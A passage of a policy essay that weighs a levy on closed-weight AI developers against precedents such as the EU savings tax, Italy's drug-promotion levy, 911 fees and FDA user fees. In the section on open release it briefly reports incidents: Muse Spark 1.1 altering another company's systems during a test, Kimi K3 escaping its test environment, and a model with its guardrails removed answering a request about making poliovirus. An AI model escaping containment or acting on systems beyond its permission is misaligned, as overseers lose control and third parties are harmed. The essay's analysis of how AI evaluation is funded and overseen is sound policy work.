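A levy high enough to make developers publish their weights would lose most of its revenue. Suppose the break-even rate were 39% of revenue. A levy at that rate would raise $39 billion a year on $100 billion of closed-model revenue, while evaluators might need $100 million. If developers then published their weights to avoid the levy, the fund would receive very little, even though the open models would still need testing.

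Setting the budget first and then choosing a rate to meet it would not remove this problem. If developers with half of the revenue published their weights, the rate for the others would double, giving them a stronger reason to publish too. This hardly matters at low rates, because even if 90% of the tax base disappeared, a 0.1% rate would rise only to 1%, far below any plausible break-even point.

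So a levy can be a dependable source of money or a strong push toward open weights, but not both for long. A government that wanted more open weights could pay for them directly. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, mentioned subsidies for open models as one possibility in its 2024 *Recommendations*. If the subsidies worked, they would also shrink the levy's base, but lawmakers could at least set the rate according to what evaluation costs.

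### What happened when the EU taxed secret savings

Nobody has yet taxed closed weights, but the EU has taxed secret bank accounts. Before July 2005, a German with an undeclared Swiss account paid no tax on the interest, and Swiss law prevented the bank from telling the German authorities. The EU's Savings Directive let such people choose either to have the bank report their interest or to remain anonymous and pay a tax that the bank withheld. The tax started at 15% of the interest and rose to 20% in 2008 and 35% in 2011. Three quarters of the proceeds went to the savers' home countries.

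Johannesen (2014), in *Tax evasion and Swiss bank deposits*, measured the response with quarterly data from the Bank for International Settlements. The study compared Swiss deposits owned by EU residents, who faced the new tax, with those owned by people elsewhere, who did not. The two groups' deposits had followed similar trends since the mid-1990s, but between April and September 2005 the EU residents' deposits fell by 30–40% relative to the others. The fall came so close to the start of the tax that another cause is unlikely. Luxembourg, Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man also took part in the scheme, and EU residents' deposits there fell by 15–30%.

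Little of this money seems to have become visible to the tax authorities. Savers let their banks report only about 6% of Swiss interest in 2005 and 11% in 2007, and some of those people were probably declaring it already. Others could have brought their money home, where a Greek paid 10% tax on interest and a Dane could pay 47%. If many savers had done this, deposits from low-tax countries should have fallen more, but Johannesen found no significant difference.

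The savers found other ways to avoid the tax. In the estimates that Johannesen considers more reliable, EU residents' deposits in Panama and Macao, which had stayed out of the scheme, roughly quadrupled. These deposits started from a small base, so they account for only part of the missing money. Swiss deposits held on paper by owners in Panama also rose, by between 64% and 129% depending on the method. The University of Copenhagen's *Economist spots tax haven loophole in EU legislation* explains that the tax applied only to accounts in a person's own name. A saver could transfer the account to a shell company in Panama, and the Swiss bank would no longer treat the owner as an EU citizen.

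Savers reacted strongly to this modest tax because it was so easy to escape. On an account that paid 3% interest, a 15% tax on the interest cost 0.45% of the balance a year. The AI levy's low rate would likewise not by itself prevent avoidance if a developer could escape the levy by changing a contract or a line in its accounts.

In other respects the levy should do better. A saver can move money to Macao in an afternoon, but OpenAI cannot relocate its American customers. Most of the savers were also already evading tax, and a company with auditors and shareholders may be more cautious. But developers would have even less reason than savers to choose openness. A Dane who declared the interest paid up to 47% of it in tax rather than 15%, while a developer that published its weights might lose most of its revenue to avoid a 0.1% levy.

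Switzerland paid member states more than €3 billion under the savings tax agreement, according to the Swiss government's *Tax policy*. But the secrecy ended only when the parties removed the option of paying the tax instead of disclosing information. The EU repealed the directive in November 2015 because it overlapped with newer rules on exchanging information, as Tax Journal's *ECOFIN repeals savings tax directive* (2015) reported. Since 2017, Switzerland and the EU have automatically exchanged information on savers, covering dividends and other capital income as well as interest. If the goal is outside access to closed models, this is a reason to require access by law and spend the levy only on using that access.

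### How developers could avoid the levy

In the game, a developer that complies opens its model only as far as the threshold requires. Real developers would probably do the same, so the legal definition of "open" would determine how open their models become.

The cheapest way to avoid the tax would be to publish a weaker version of the model than the one on sale. Even if the law exempted each version separately, a developer could publish the basic version of a strong model, train it further in private and sell the result as the same product. Tax officials could ask evaluators to test both versions on the same questions. If the version on sale did much better than the published one, its revenue would remain taxable.

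A late release would be harder to object to. Suppose a model earns $1 billion in its first year and $100 million in its second. A developer that published the weights after a year would owe $1 million for the first year and save $100,000 in the second. It would keep nearly all of the revenue, and outsiders would get an old model that is still useful for research. The delay would also give governments time to prepare, which is why NTIA calls the time between an ability appearing in closed models and in open ones the "policymaking runway". Evaluators could spend that year testing the closed model if they had access.

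A worse response would be for a developer to let anyone download its weights but forbid them to publish test results. The developer would escape the levy, and independent evaluators would stay away because a university's lawyers would take such a license seriously. People with bad intentions would ignore the license. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's open weights, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the license prohibited this.

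The last way to avoid the tax is to keep the strongest models inside the company. A developer could use such a model to write software or design drugs, and sell those instead of access to the model. At a rate of 0.1%, this would rarely be worth doing for tax reasons alone, since a company would give up a dollar of sales to save a tenth of a cent. But companies have other reasons to use their best models internally, so the minimum payment for such models would still matter. At a high rate, there would be a real danger of developers keeping models internal to avoid the tax, and outsiders cannot test an internal model even as paying customers.

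Johannesen concludes that people switch easily between methods of tax evasion, so a narrow measure mostly shifts evasion to other methods, and governments should make such measures as broad as possible. The same reasoning applies to this levy. Taxing only closed weights makes it narrower and lets companies argue about which weights count as closed. If the levy covered every large AI developer, companies would still argue about revenue and internal use, but they would gain nothing by publishing a token model or writing a clever license.

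### The risk of rewarding open release

The levy would reward developers for releasing their weights, a step they cannot reverse because people who download the weights keep their copies. Özcan and colleagues add that users can cheaply retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, and that even well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes an incident involving Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that Meta sells access to. During a cybersecurity test, the model reached the internet because an outside testing firm had set up the test wrongly, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy argues that this is no reason to test it less thoroughly. Under the levy, Meta would owe money on version 1.1, which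 it can switch off, but nothing on version 1.2, which it could not recall once published.

The reply is that outsiders can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission, and one of MacCarthy's own examples supports this. Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, took a Chinese open-weight model that no longer had its guardrails and asked it how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. Yoon did not need an invitation, an agreed list of questions or the developer's approval to publish, all of which METR had to negotiate at OpenAI. Cybersecurity researchers also reported that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment.

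This is a good argument that open weights help research, but a weaker one that they improve safety. When an evaluator finds a flaw in a closed model, the developer can fix it for every customer that day. After Yoon's finding, the developer could not change the copies that people had already downloaded. Free access makes testing easier after release, but testing an open-weight model is most valuable before release, when the developer controls access just as it does for a closed model.

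Safety testing of open models can be useful even if criminals will remove the safeguards, because a test can measure what a model can do without them, and the result could persuade a developer not to publish the model. MacCarthy answers people who think such testing is pointless by saying that safety features can also be stripped from closed models, for instance by fine-tuning them through the developer's service. This is only partly convincing, because the developer can watch for such attempts and close the account. MacCarthy also thinks a government could make banned weights much harder to get by acting against the sites that host them and the cloud companies that run them, although it could not remove every copy.

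A company that publishes its weights may still keep much of its other work closed. Qiu and colleagues reproduce ratings of AI models by the share of their components that the developer kept fully closed. Meta's Llama 3, with published weights, scored 80%, and OpenAI's GPT-4, with closed weights, scored 82%. Meta's first Llama scored 43%, which suggests that the company had become more secretive. Mistral-7B, another open-weight model, scored 71%, while the closed models Gemini and Claude 2 scored 92%. The only models that scored zero were older ones such as Pythia and T5. The ratings, which stop at 2024, show that open-weight developers tended to disclose more, but the difference can be tiny.

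Safety reports follow a similar pattern. Özcan and colleagues report that when Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025, it published no assessment of them against its own safety framework. Mistral had published a framework for moderating what users type in, but nothing on testing what its models could do. An exemption for open weights would therefore excuse some companies that tell the public very little about safety.

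It might still make sense to spend more of the fund on closed models. NTIA regarded them as a good guide to what open-weight models would later be able to do, and recommended independent or government audits of certain closed models partly for that reason. But this reasoning doesn't justify exempting open-weight developers from paying, or forbidding evaluators to spend the fund's money on open-weight models.

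### The US review of closed models

The American government has already tried treating closed models differently. An executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a voluntary review in which developers give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. In August the White House told companies that the review would exclude open-weight models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. They described an exemption for open-weight models in general, but Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, mentioned only those made by US companies. The public could not check which description was correct because the White House had not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

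The rules for choosing models are also secret. They depend on a model's ability in cyberattack and defense, which government agencies measure with classified tests, according to the Chinese-language report *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had campaigned together against early restrictions on open models, arguing that open models increase competition and improve cyber defense, and that restrictions would leave the market to a few closed developers.

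Open models were probably exempted because of competition with China, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). In the same report, Martijn Rasser of the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project complained that a voluntary scheme for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies. A levy with a published rate would be predictable, but its cost would fall on the same companies.

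The review also suggests roughly how little a small levy would change. A model that earns $10 billion a year brings in about $820 million in 30 days. A month's delay could cost its developer a good part of that, though customers would keep paying for older models. A levy of 0.1% on that model's revenue would cost $10 million a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have not escaped the review by publishing the weights of their leading models. This is weak evidence, since the scheme is new and voluntary and a developer can use the 30 days for its own preparations. But if the prospect of such a delay does not persuade them to publish, the levy surely won't.

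By December the White House had moved toward arrangements that cover whole companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceX, Meta and Nvidia had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Meta and Nvidia develop open models, so a levy on closed weights alone would exempt part of their business from paying for outside scrutiny just after both had agreed to accept it.

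## Whether earmarked money reaches its purpose

Suppose a levy on the developers of closed models raises $100 million, which the law reserves for outside evaluators. Next year's legislature will also need money for hospitals and schools, and it can change the law. Even if it doesn't, officials still have to use the money to get tests completed.

### The case for earmarking and the case against

*The Economics of Earmarked Taxes* (1963), by the economist James Buchanan, is the classic defense of earmarking. When every tax goes into one budget, voters can only support or oppose the whole package. Someone who would pay $50 more for roads, but nothing more for the army, has no way to vote for that. If a fuel tax funds only roads, drivers can weigh what they pay against what they get, and they may accept a higher tax for better roads.

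This argument doesn't fit a levy on closed weights very well. The drivers who pay for the fuel also use the roads, whereas AI developers would pay the levy and most of the benefit would go to the hospitals, banks and members of the public that rely on their models. A developer could reasonably want the levy abolished even if the tests were worth many times their cost.

Earmarking can also protect a program from yearly budget fights. This matters for AI testing, which is easier to cut than road repair because drivers notice potholes but hardly anyone notices flaws that went undetected. An evaluator also needs to know that it will have money in two years before it can hire people away from AI companies.

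The main objection is that money is interchangeable. Suppose a government spends $60 million a year from general taxation on AI testing, then introduces a levy that raises another $50 million for it. If the government cuts its own contribution to $10 million, testing still gets $60 million, and the levy has in effect paid for something else, even though an auditor would find that every dollar of it went to evaluators. An earmark by itself guarantees more testing only if it raises more than the government would have spent anyway. Britain already gives its AI Security Institute £66 million a year, so a levy of £50 million there might just save the Treasury £50 million. The US government spends much less on this work, so it has less to cut.

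Earmarking also makes spending depend on what the tax yields. Delaware charges telephone customers a monthly fee for its emergency-call system. The fee stayed at 60 cents for many years while the system's costs rose, and the state raised it to 90 cents only in October 2026, according to NGA's *Where Your 911 Fees Actually Go* (2026), a post by a supplier of such systems. A levy can also bring in too much, and then the fund has to pay for tests of little value or leave the money unspent.

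### Italy's levy on drug promotion

Drug companies have little reason to compare their own product with a cheaper rival, or to test an old drug whose patent has expired. Italy therefore makes every drug company that operates there contribute 5% of its yearly promotional spending to a national fund. A share of the fund pays for an independent clinical research program run by the Italian medicines agency, AIFA, according to its page *Independent clinical research*.

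The Italian levy is the closest precedent for a levy on closed weights. Both charge companies for a practice that critics blame for a lack of independent evidence, and use the money to produce such evidence. *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion*, a study of how the industry polices its advertising in Britain and Sweden, called the Italian levy an attractive model. Higher fines for misleading advertisements would not change how companies choose, design and publish their trials.

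Law 326 of 2003, which created the levy, reserves half of the fund for treating patients, either with drugs for rare diseases or with promising drugs, not yet on the market, for serious illnesses. The other half has to cover an independent drug information center, safety monitoring, training and research, so research has no guaranteed share. *Rare disease clinical trials in Italy (2022–May 2026)* (De Paola, Galliccia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Italy later added 2% to the original 5%.

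AIFA chooses the topics, then invites and ranks proposals from researchers at non-commercial institutions. For example, AIFA's *Call 2017 Independent Research into Medicinal Products* limited proposals to areas the agency had named, such as antimicrobial resistance, but allowed new trials, observational studies and reviews of earlier work. A 2025 call on rare diseases drew 100 proposals, and in June 2026 AIFA selected 19 of them, worth €17.55 million in total (AIFA 2026). A second 2025 call offered €20 million and drew more than 100 proposals. So even after two decades, far more researchers want this money than the fund can pay for.

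The first three calls, from 2005 to 2007, approved 151 studies for about €78 million. By 2018 AIFA had made nine calls and supported 282 studies, according to De Paola and colleagues. The best evidence on what became of them comes from GIMBE, an Italian foundation for evidence-based medicine, which traced all 207 projects funded between 2005 and 2009. Tognaccini (2016), in *La ricerca indipendente?*, reported the results:

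| Status in early 2016 | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Finished and published | 102 | 49% |
| Finished but not published | 22 | 11% |
| Still running | 36 | 17% |
| Stopped early | 44 | 21% |
| Never started | 3 | 1% |

AIFA had paid €9.6 million to the studies that stopped early and €4.7 million to those that finished without publishing. The largest share of the first amount went to studies that could not recruit enough patients. Another €1.3 million went to studies that could not get the drug or placebo they needed. An AI evaluation could fail in a similar way if the fund paid a team and the developer then refused to give that team access to the model.

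GIMBE described the €9.6 million as waste, and Italian researchers objected. Traversa, Masiero and colleagues (2016), in *Italian program for independent research on drugs*, point out that AIFA released money only as researchers reached agreed milestones, and that the researchers' institutions had to return any money they had not yet committed. These rules limit the loss from a stopped study but do not recover money already spent. Traversa had helped run the program, so this is not a neutral defense.

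Their figures are still useful. They followed 62 projects on rare diseases and found publications from 39 (63%). Of 894 trials tracked in Switzerland, Germany and Canada, 59% had led to a full publication after a median of 11.6 years. Italy's record looks ordinary or slightly better by comparison, and GIMBE's president agreed that the program had produced important studies. About half of AI evaluations might likewise fail to produce a published report, and that alone would not prove the fund was badly run.

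One of the 62 projects shows why a government might want such a fund. Researchers gave 251 previously untreated patients with severe hemophilia a clotting protein made either from donated blood plasma or from genetically engineered cells. Patients on the engineered version were nearly twice as likely to develop antibodies that stop the protein from working. A company selling that version would have been unlikely to pay for the trial. Italy was spending about €200 million a year on the protein, and 80% of what it used was the engineered version, although the plasma version cost at least 30% less. Traversa and colleagues calculate that switching to the plasma version would save more in one year than all the rare-disease studies had cost.

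The program was slow, however. An average of 515 days passed between AIFA approving a grant and the study starting, and the rare-disease projects took a median of 74 months from contract to publication. A developer could replace a model several times in that time. AI evaluators don't have to recruit patients, so they could work much faster, but they would also have to wait for contracts and payments. An AI fund would need to approve evaluators in advance and pay them from a standing budget when a new model appears.

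### Why the Italian program stalled

AIFA opened a call in 2012 but did not finalize it until March 2016. By then the whole program was on hold. Traversa and colleagues mention skepticism about the role and quality of independent research, and suspect that officials lost patience because the first studies produced no quick results. The levy remained law throughout, but earmarked money funds research only if somebody issues the calls and signs the contracts.

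According to Tognaccini, research funding had also fallen, from about €35 million in 2005 to less than €10 million in 2009, before recovering to just over €12 million for the 2012 call. Sandra Petraglia, who headed AIFA's research office, attributed the fall to companies spending less on promotion, and said the agency had not changed the percentage or how it divided the fund.

That was arguably good for doctors, who may have received less advertising, but patients with rare diseases needed trials as much as before. A levy on closed weights has the same weakness, because it would raise less if developers lost sales or published their weights, even if there was just as much to test. Italy could have kept research funding at €35 million in 2009 by fixing the budget and adjusting the rate, but the rate would have had to rise from 5% to more than 17%. Companies would probably have fought that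 increase or cut their promotion further. A reserve built in the first years would have been easier to defend.

### Emergency-call fees

Americans pay a small charge on their phone bills to fund the 911 emergency number. States and other jurisdictions collected $4.03 billion this way in 2023, according to the *Sixteenth Annual Report to Congress on State Collection and Distribution of 911* (2024) from the FCC, the federal telecommunications regulator. The FCC found that Nevada, New Jersey and New York had spent $215.7 million of it, or 5.35%, on other things. The share was almost the same, 5.33%, in the FCC's *15th annual 911 fee report 2023* (2023). In 2018, five states diverted $197.9 million, or about 7.5%, according to the FCC (2019).

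Overall, about 95% of the money goes where it should, but in some states the earmark barely works. New Jersey's fee raised $131 million in 2023. The state told the FCC that the money helps pay for programs with a combined budget of $475 million, including $338 million for the "remaining operating budget" of the State Police. The three programs that clearly concern emergency calls have a combined budget of $24.7 million. Even if the fee paid for those three in full, more than $100 million would be left for policing, the National Guard and other programs.

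New Jersey does keep the fee in a separate account, the 9-1-1 System and Emergency Response Trust Fund, but almost anything the police do can count as emergency response. New York's own law allowed the state to divert the money. As of 2016, the statute sent about 41% of a monthly $1.20 fee on each mobile device to the state's general budget and reserved $25.5 million for the state police, according to NPSTC's *FCC*, a post by a public-safety telecommunications group.

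For years federal law had the same gap, because it told the FCC to compare a state's spending with the purposes that the state itself had specified for the fee. In December 2020 Congress had the FCC decide which uses are acceptable. Since October 2021 the FCC has accepted only spending on 911 services and on running the centers that answer the calls. The new definition makes diversion easier to identify, but New Jersey and New York have continued to divert money.

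Rhode Island and West Virginia were among the five states that the FCC named for diverting 911 fees in 2018, but it named neither for 2022 or 2023. Since October 2019, Rhode Island has paid all its fee revenue into a restricted account that is the only source of money for its 911 agency. West Virginia received none of the $109.25 million in federal 911 grants available in 2019 because it had diverted fees, according to NGA, which cites the state's own auditors. These are only two states, and the FCC changed its rules between those lists, so it is unclear whether the restricted account or the lost grants made the difference.

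### Tobacco money

In 1998 the American states settled their lawsuits against the big tobacco companies in return for yearly payments. In fiscal year 2026 they will collect $21.7 billion from the settlement and tobacco taxes, and will spend $728.6 million of it, or 3.4%, on preventing tobacco use and helping people quit. These figures come from *Broken Promises to Our Children*, a report that the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids publishes with other health charities. The CDC, the federal public health agency, recommends that the states spend a combined $3.3 billion on this work. They will collect more than six times that amount, but only Maine spends as much as the CDC recommends.

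The settlement never legally required the states to spend the money on prevention, so this was not strictly a failed earmark, although the title of the charities' report suggests it was. Kentucky received $94.4 million and directed none of it specifically to tobacco prevention, according to LexingtonKY.news' *Kentucky receives $94.4M tobacco settlement, but prevention funding lags*. Some of the money went to funds for early childhood and health care, which may well be good uses. The 3.4% figure is also a harsh measure, because it includes ordinary tobacco taxes, which many people would expect to pay for general services.

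The tobacco case shows that a shared understanding of what money is for has little effect unless it is written into law. Everyone knew why the companies were paying, but the states still spent nearly all the money on other things. A legal earmark alone doesn't explain the gap between tobacco's 3.4% and the 911 fee's 95%, because emergency-call centers also have to pay their staff every month, and voters notice when nobody answers the phone. AI evaluation is more like tobacco prevention, since the benefits come later and nobody can identify the people who were saved. An AI levy would therefore need stronger legal protection than the 911 fee to do equally well.

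### Whether the levy would displace other money

Philanthropists, governments and AI companies already pay for some evaluation, and each could spend less once the levy started, an effect economists call crowding out. A donor who cares only about how much testing gets done has a reason to give $1 less for every $1 the levy provides. The reason to cut back is weaker for donors who want the credit or want a particular question answered.

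James Andreoni and Abigail Payne studied more than 8,000 American charities in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (2011). They found that when a charity received a government grant, its other donations fell by about 75% of the grant. Nearly all of the fall happened because the charities put less effort into raising money.

At that rate, $50 million in grants from the levy would increase evaluators' income by only $12.5 million. The real figure could be higher or lower. Evaluators such as METR depend on a few large foundations rather than thousands of small donors, and a foundation that sees METR receive $10 million from the levy can easily move its next grant elsewhere. Much of the redirected money would probably go to other AI safety work.

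Displacing some private donations would be welcome. If $10 million of public money from the levy replaced $10 million of donations, it would pay for no extra tests, but evaluators would depend less on people who get richer as the AI industry grows, which is the conflict that worries Bak-Coleman. The obvious way to prevent crowding out is to have the fund only match private donations, but evaluators would then still depend on those donors. The fund's designers therefore have to decide whether their main goal is to increase the amount of testing or to make it more independent.

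Italy offers some evidence that a levy need not displace all other funding. The number of non-profit trials fell by 38% between 2008 and 2012, while AIFA's fund was small and it was issuing fewer calls for proposals. If the levy had only replaced other funding, other sources should have made up some of the shortfall as the levy money shrank. They evidently did not make up enough, though Italy was also in a deep recession, which would have hurt other funders too. In at least one case, AIFA joined a charity, Telethon, in funding a study so that the researchers could treat more patients. The study tested gene therapy in children born without a working immune system, and all ten patients were alive after four years.

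Government money is at greater risk, because the legislature that creates the levy also controls the budget that the levy's revenue might replace. The law can require the government to maintain its spending, but this is hard to enforce for long. If the government kept its promise to maintain £66 million while prices rose, it would still be cutting spending in real terms, and nobody could prove how much it would have increased spending without the levy.

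Companies might respond in the same way, by refusing evaluators' requests for free credits because they have already paid the levy. A $10 million levy bill would be 25 times the value of METR's credits for the OpenAI inquiry. The law could prevent such refusals by requiring developers to provide reasonable amounts of free access and computing on top of the levy.

### What the law should contain

How the law defines the purpose matters most, as New Jersey's case shows. A fund for "AI safety" could pay for police software or a ministry's own chatbot, so the law should reserve the money for independent evaluation of AI models and, up to a limit, the fund's running costs. It should also set aside a fixed share for testing alone, because half of Italy's fund was split among research, drug information and safety monitoring.

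A restricted account like Rhode Island's helps as long as the law tightly defines what the money can be used for. Money left unspent at the end of the year should stay in the account, or the fund's managers will rush to spend it and never build up a reserve. The law should also let them spend the money without a new vote each year, because otherwise the evaluators will again have to compete for funding in every annual budget.

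None of this would have prevented AIFA's four-year delay, because nobody had taken the money. To prevent such a delay, the law would have to set deadlines for opening calls and awarding grants, and require the fund to publish what it has collected, what it has paid out and which evaluations have produced a report. AIFA has partly applied this lesson since its 2012 call by holding back the last part of each grant until the researchers publish.

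Someone also has to check that companies pay what they owe. Eight states, Washington, D.C. and Guam told the FCC that they had no power to audit phone companies' 911 payments, and most of the states with that power did not use it in 2023. An AI levy would involve far fewer companies, so auditing all of them every year would be feasible.

Penalties are harder to arrange because nobody can withhold grants from Congress, as the federal government could from West Virginia, and a later Congress can repeal any earmark. The companies that pay the levy may be the best available guard against diversion. If the law made the government refund any money it spent on something else, OpenAI and Google would have a financial reason to watch the fund's accounts and sue if money were diverted. The European Commission already does something similar when it deducts a surplus from later supervisory fees.

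## How the companies that pay can gain influence over the fund

If OpenAI and Google watch the fund's accounts for diverted money, they will also see which tests it pays for, and some of those tests could embarrass them or delay a product. Levy capture happens when those who pay into a fund, or get their income from it, steer its money or priorities, even if nobody takes a bribe. *Models for financing the regulation of pharmaceutical promotion* describes how an agency that depends on an industry for its income might change its decisions to keep that income.

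Capture of an AI evaluation fund could happen in several ways:

- The levy expires every few years, and developers support its renewal only on terms they like.
- Developers get seats on the fund's board, or a say in who sits there.
- A developer that pays a large part of the levy threatens to take its business elsewhere.
- Developers influence the agenda, so that the fund spends its money on whether chatbots are polite and neglects whether they can hack.
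- Evaluators who live on the grants come to run the fund, and it keeps buying the tests they already know how to do.

### Bargaining over American drug fees

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA, the American drug regulator, to review their applications for new medicines. These fees made up more than 70% of the agency's budget for human drugs in fiscal year 2025, according to *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* (Ziaks, Koda and colleagues, 2026).

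Congress lets the FDA collect the fees for only five years at a time. Before each renewal, the agency and the industry negotiate in private and agree on a "commitment letter", a list of what the FDA will do in return for the money. The current law expires in September 2027, and the next agreement has to reach Congress by January 15 of that year, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). Without a renewal, the agency could no longer collect the fees that make up most of its drug budget. So neither the FDA nor Congress can easily reject the agreement, even if they dislike parts of it.

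The FDA and industry held 127 negotiating sessions to reach their latest agreement, as Orelli (2026) reported in *BIO 2026*. The FDA's *PDUFA VIII* lists twelve meetings of a group that discussed only finances, held between early November 2025 and January 8, 2026. The agency also has to consult patients, consumers and other members of the public, and it had held seven meetings with them by the end of the talks. The seventh lasted half an hour and was held to confirm that the negotiations with industry were over, according to the FDA's minutes (2026).

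Even the public meetings include many people with links to the industry. Ziaks and colleagues looked up 54 participants in the meetings for the previous renewal and found that 45 (83%) had financial, leadership or collaborative ties to drug companies. Most participants came from patient groups. A patient group that takes a drug company's donation has a reason not to offend the donor, though it may still argue honestly for its members.

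The industry does get results from these talks. The FDA had proposed a $10 million penalty for companies that first test a drug on people overseas. By April 2026, the negotiators had replaced it with a $2 million fee cut for companies that run these trials in the United States, BioCentury (2026) reported. The change shows the industry's bargaining power, but it didn't make drugs less safe, because the penalty was meant to bring trials to America. The industry also didn't get everything it might have wanted. Makers of rare-disease drugs pay no application fee, but under the proposal they would owe half of one when they first seek approval to sell such a drug for a common disease, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

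The earlier renewals are more worrying. For *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, Mitchell, Trivedi and Bach (2022) read every renewal law passed by then. Congress had used them to change the evidence a drug needs for approval, what companies may tell doctors, and when cheaper generic drugs can enter the market. Most of the changes favored the industry by lowering standards, shortening reviews or giving companies a larger role in the FDA's decisions. Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained that the five-year renewal cycle allows "too much opportunity for mischief from both sides of the political aisle."

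This doesn't prove that the fees caused the changes. Many members of Congress wanted faster approvals anyway, and Mitchell and colleagues conclude only that dependence on the fees "may advantage" the industry. Patient groups can use the renewals too. Before the 2012 renewal, Gilhooley noted in *Drug User Fee Reform* that it would put drug reform on the legislative agenda. But companies can afford to attend 127 sessions and most patient groups can't, so a law that expires regularly will tend to favor the companies.

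### What the FDA promised in return

The FDA accepted deadlines in exchange for the fees. It has six months to review a priority drug, which is one that offers a significant improvement over existing treatments. It had twelve months for most other drugs until 1997, and ten after that. The agency had to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten, and it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its targets.

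Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. Once the FDA had deadlines for its reviews, approvals piled up just before them. A priority drug still under review in its sixth month was about eight times as likely to win approval that month as one in its fourth month. By the eighth month, the chance had fallen nearly twelvefold from its peak. There was no such peak before 1992.

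Carpenter and colleagues then checked what happened to 337 of the drugs after approval. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, were 3.27 times those for other drugs. If 5% of the other drugs later got such a warning, about 15% of the drugs approved just before a deadline would have. The odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high, but such withdrawals are rare, so this figure is based on few drugs.

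One explanation is that reviewers in a hurry miss problems or leave too little time to discuss warnings for doctors. Another is that drugs with worrying data may take longer to review, so they would be more likely to come close to the deadline and also more likely to cause safety problems later. Carpenter and colleagues allowed for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status and the company's experience. They also compared these drugs with ones approved at the same stage of review before the deadlines existed, and again found more safety problems. These checks considerably weaken the second explanation, but none of them measures how worrying a drug's data looked to the reviewers.

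The data are also in dispute. FDA officials found mistakes in a 2008 study by Carpenter and two other colleagues. Carpenter acknowledged them in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but replied that the FDA's own records contained errors and that the conclusion held after corrections, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Nardinelli, who had also answered the 2008 study, challenged the 2012 study with Schick and Lanthier in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argue that the 2012 analysis contains clear errors and leaves out obvious alternative explanations. With cleaner data and more controls, they find no robust or statistically significant link between the deadlines and safety problems.

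The timing of the FDA's drug approvals clearly changed, but it is uncertain whether this harmed patients. Many patients certainly gained. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, by Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, found that approval times fell from 24.2 to 14.2 months after the fees began. It attributed about two thirds of the total fall between 1991 and 2002 to the fee laws, mostly in the first five years. A cost-benefit study of the fees, led by the economist Tomas Philipson and which Berndt also worked on, estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of well over 100,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA approved under the program and later withdrew led to the loss of at most about 56,000.

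An industry can use its influence to get something the public also wants, but it will bargain hardest for whatever helps its own business. Until 2002, the FDA could not spend the fees it collected from drug companies on monitoring drugs after approval, so the money paid for quick decisions but not for checking whether they were right.

AI developers would want quick tests too, because a delayed launch costs them sales. If the fund had to finish 90% of its tests before launch or lose money, evaluators would learn to finish on time, and they might not look closely at a strange result in the last week. The fund should publish how long its tests take, but its income shouldn't depend on how quickly it finishes them.

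### Britain's gambling levy

Britain's gambling regulator, the Gambling Commission, used to require gambling companies to contribute each year to organizations that work on research, education or treatment of gambling harm. Each company could decide how much to give and to whom, so a charity that criticized online slot machines might reasonably have worried about losing next year's donation.

Gambling companies had greatly increased their donations by 2024, but the UK government still called the system "no longer fit for purpose." In *Statutory gambling levy and stake limit for online slots* (UK Parliament, 2024), ministers said the amount of money was not the only requirement for an effective and fair system. Bak-Coleman has a similar complaint about AI evaluators, objecting to where their money comes from, so larger donations would not resolve it.

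A compulsory levy began in April 2025. Companies pay a percentage of their gross gambling yield, which is what they keep after paying out winnings. According to the government's guidance, *Statutory gambling levy*, the main rates are:

| Type of operator | Rate | Levy on a yield of £100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Most online gambling | 1.1% | £1.1 million |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% | £500,000 |
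| Bingo halls and adult gaming centres | 0.2% | £200,000 |
| Family arcades and pool betting | 0.1% | £100,000 |

The gambling levy raised just under £120 million in its first year. Half is for treatment, which the National Health Service commissions in England. Another 30% is for prevention, under a government health office and the Scottish and Welsh governments, and 20% is for research, mostly through the national research funder. Racing Post's *Government confirms plans to introduce new £100 million levy on gambling operators* says the industry has no say over the spending. A board of government departments and the Scottish and Welsh governments oversees the system. If its members can't agree, the culture department and the Treasury decide, according to the terms of reference in *Gambling Levy Programme Board*.

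This separates the companies that pay from spending decisions about as completely as a law can. Companies can still lobby ministers over the rates, but they can't cut off a particular charity. SBC News (2026) reported that the government has also published the full list of organizations that won prevention grants, worth £25.4 million in total. Journalists and rival applicants can check the list for favoritism.

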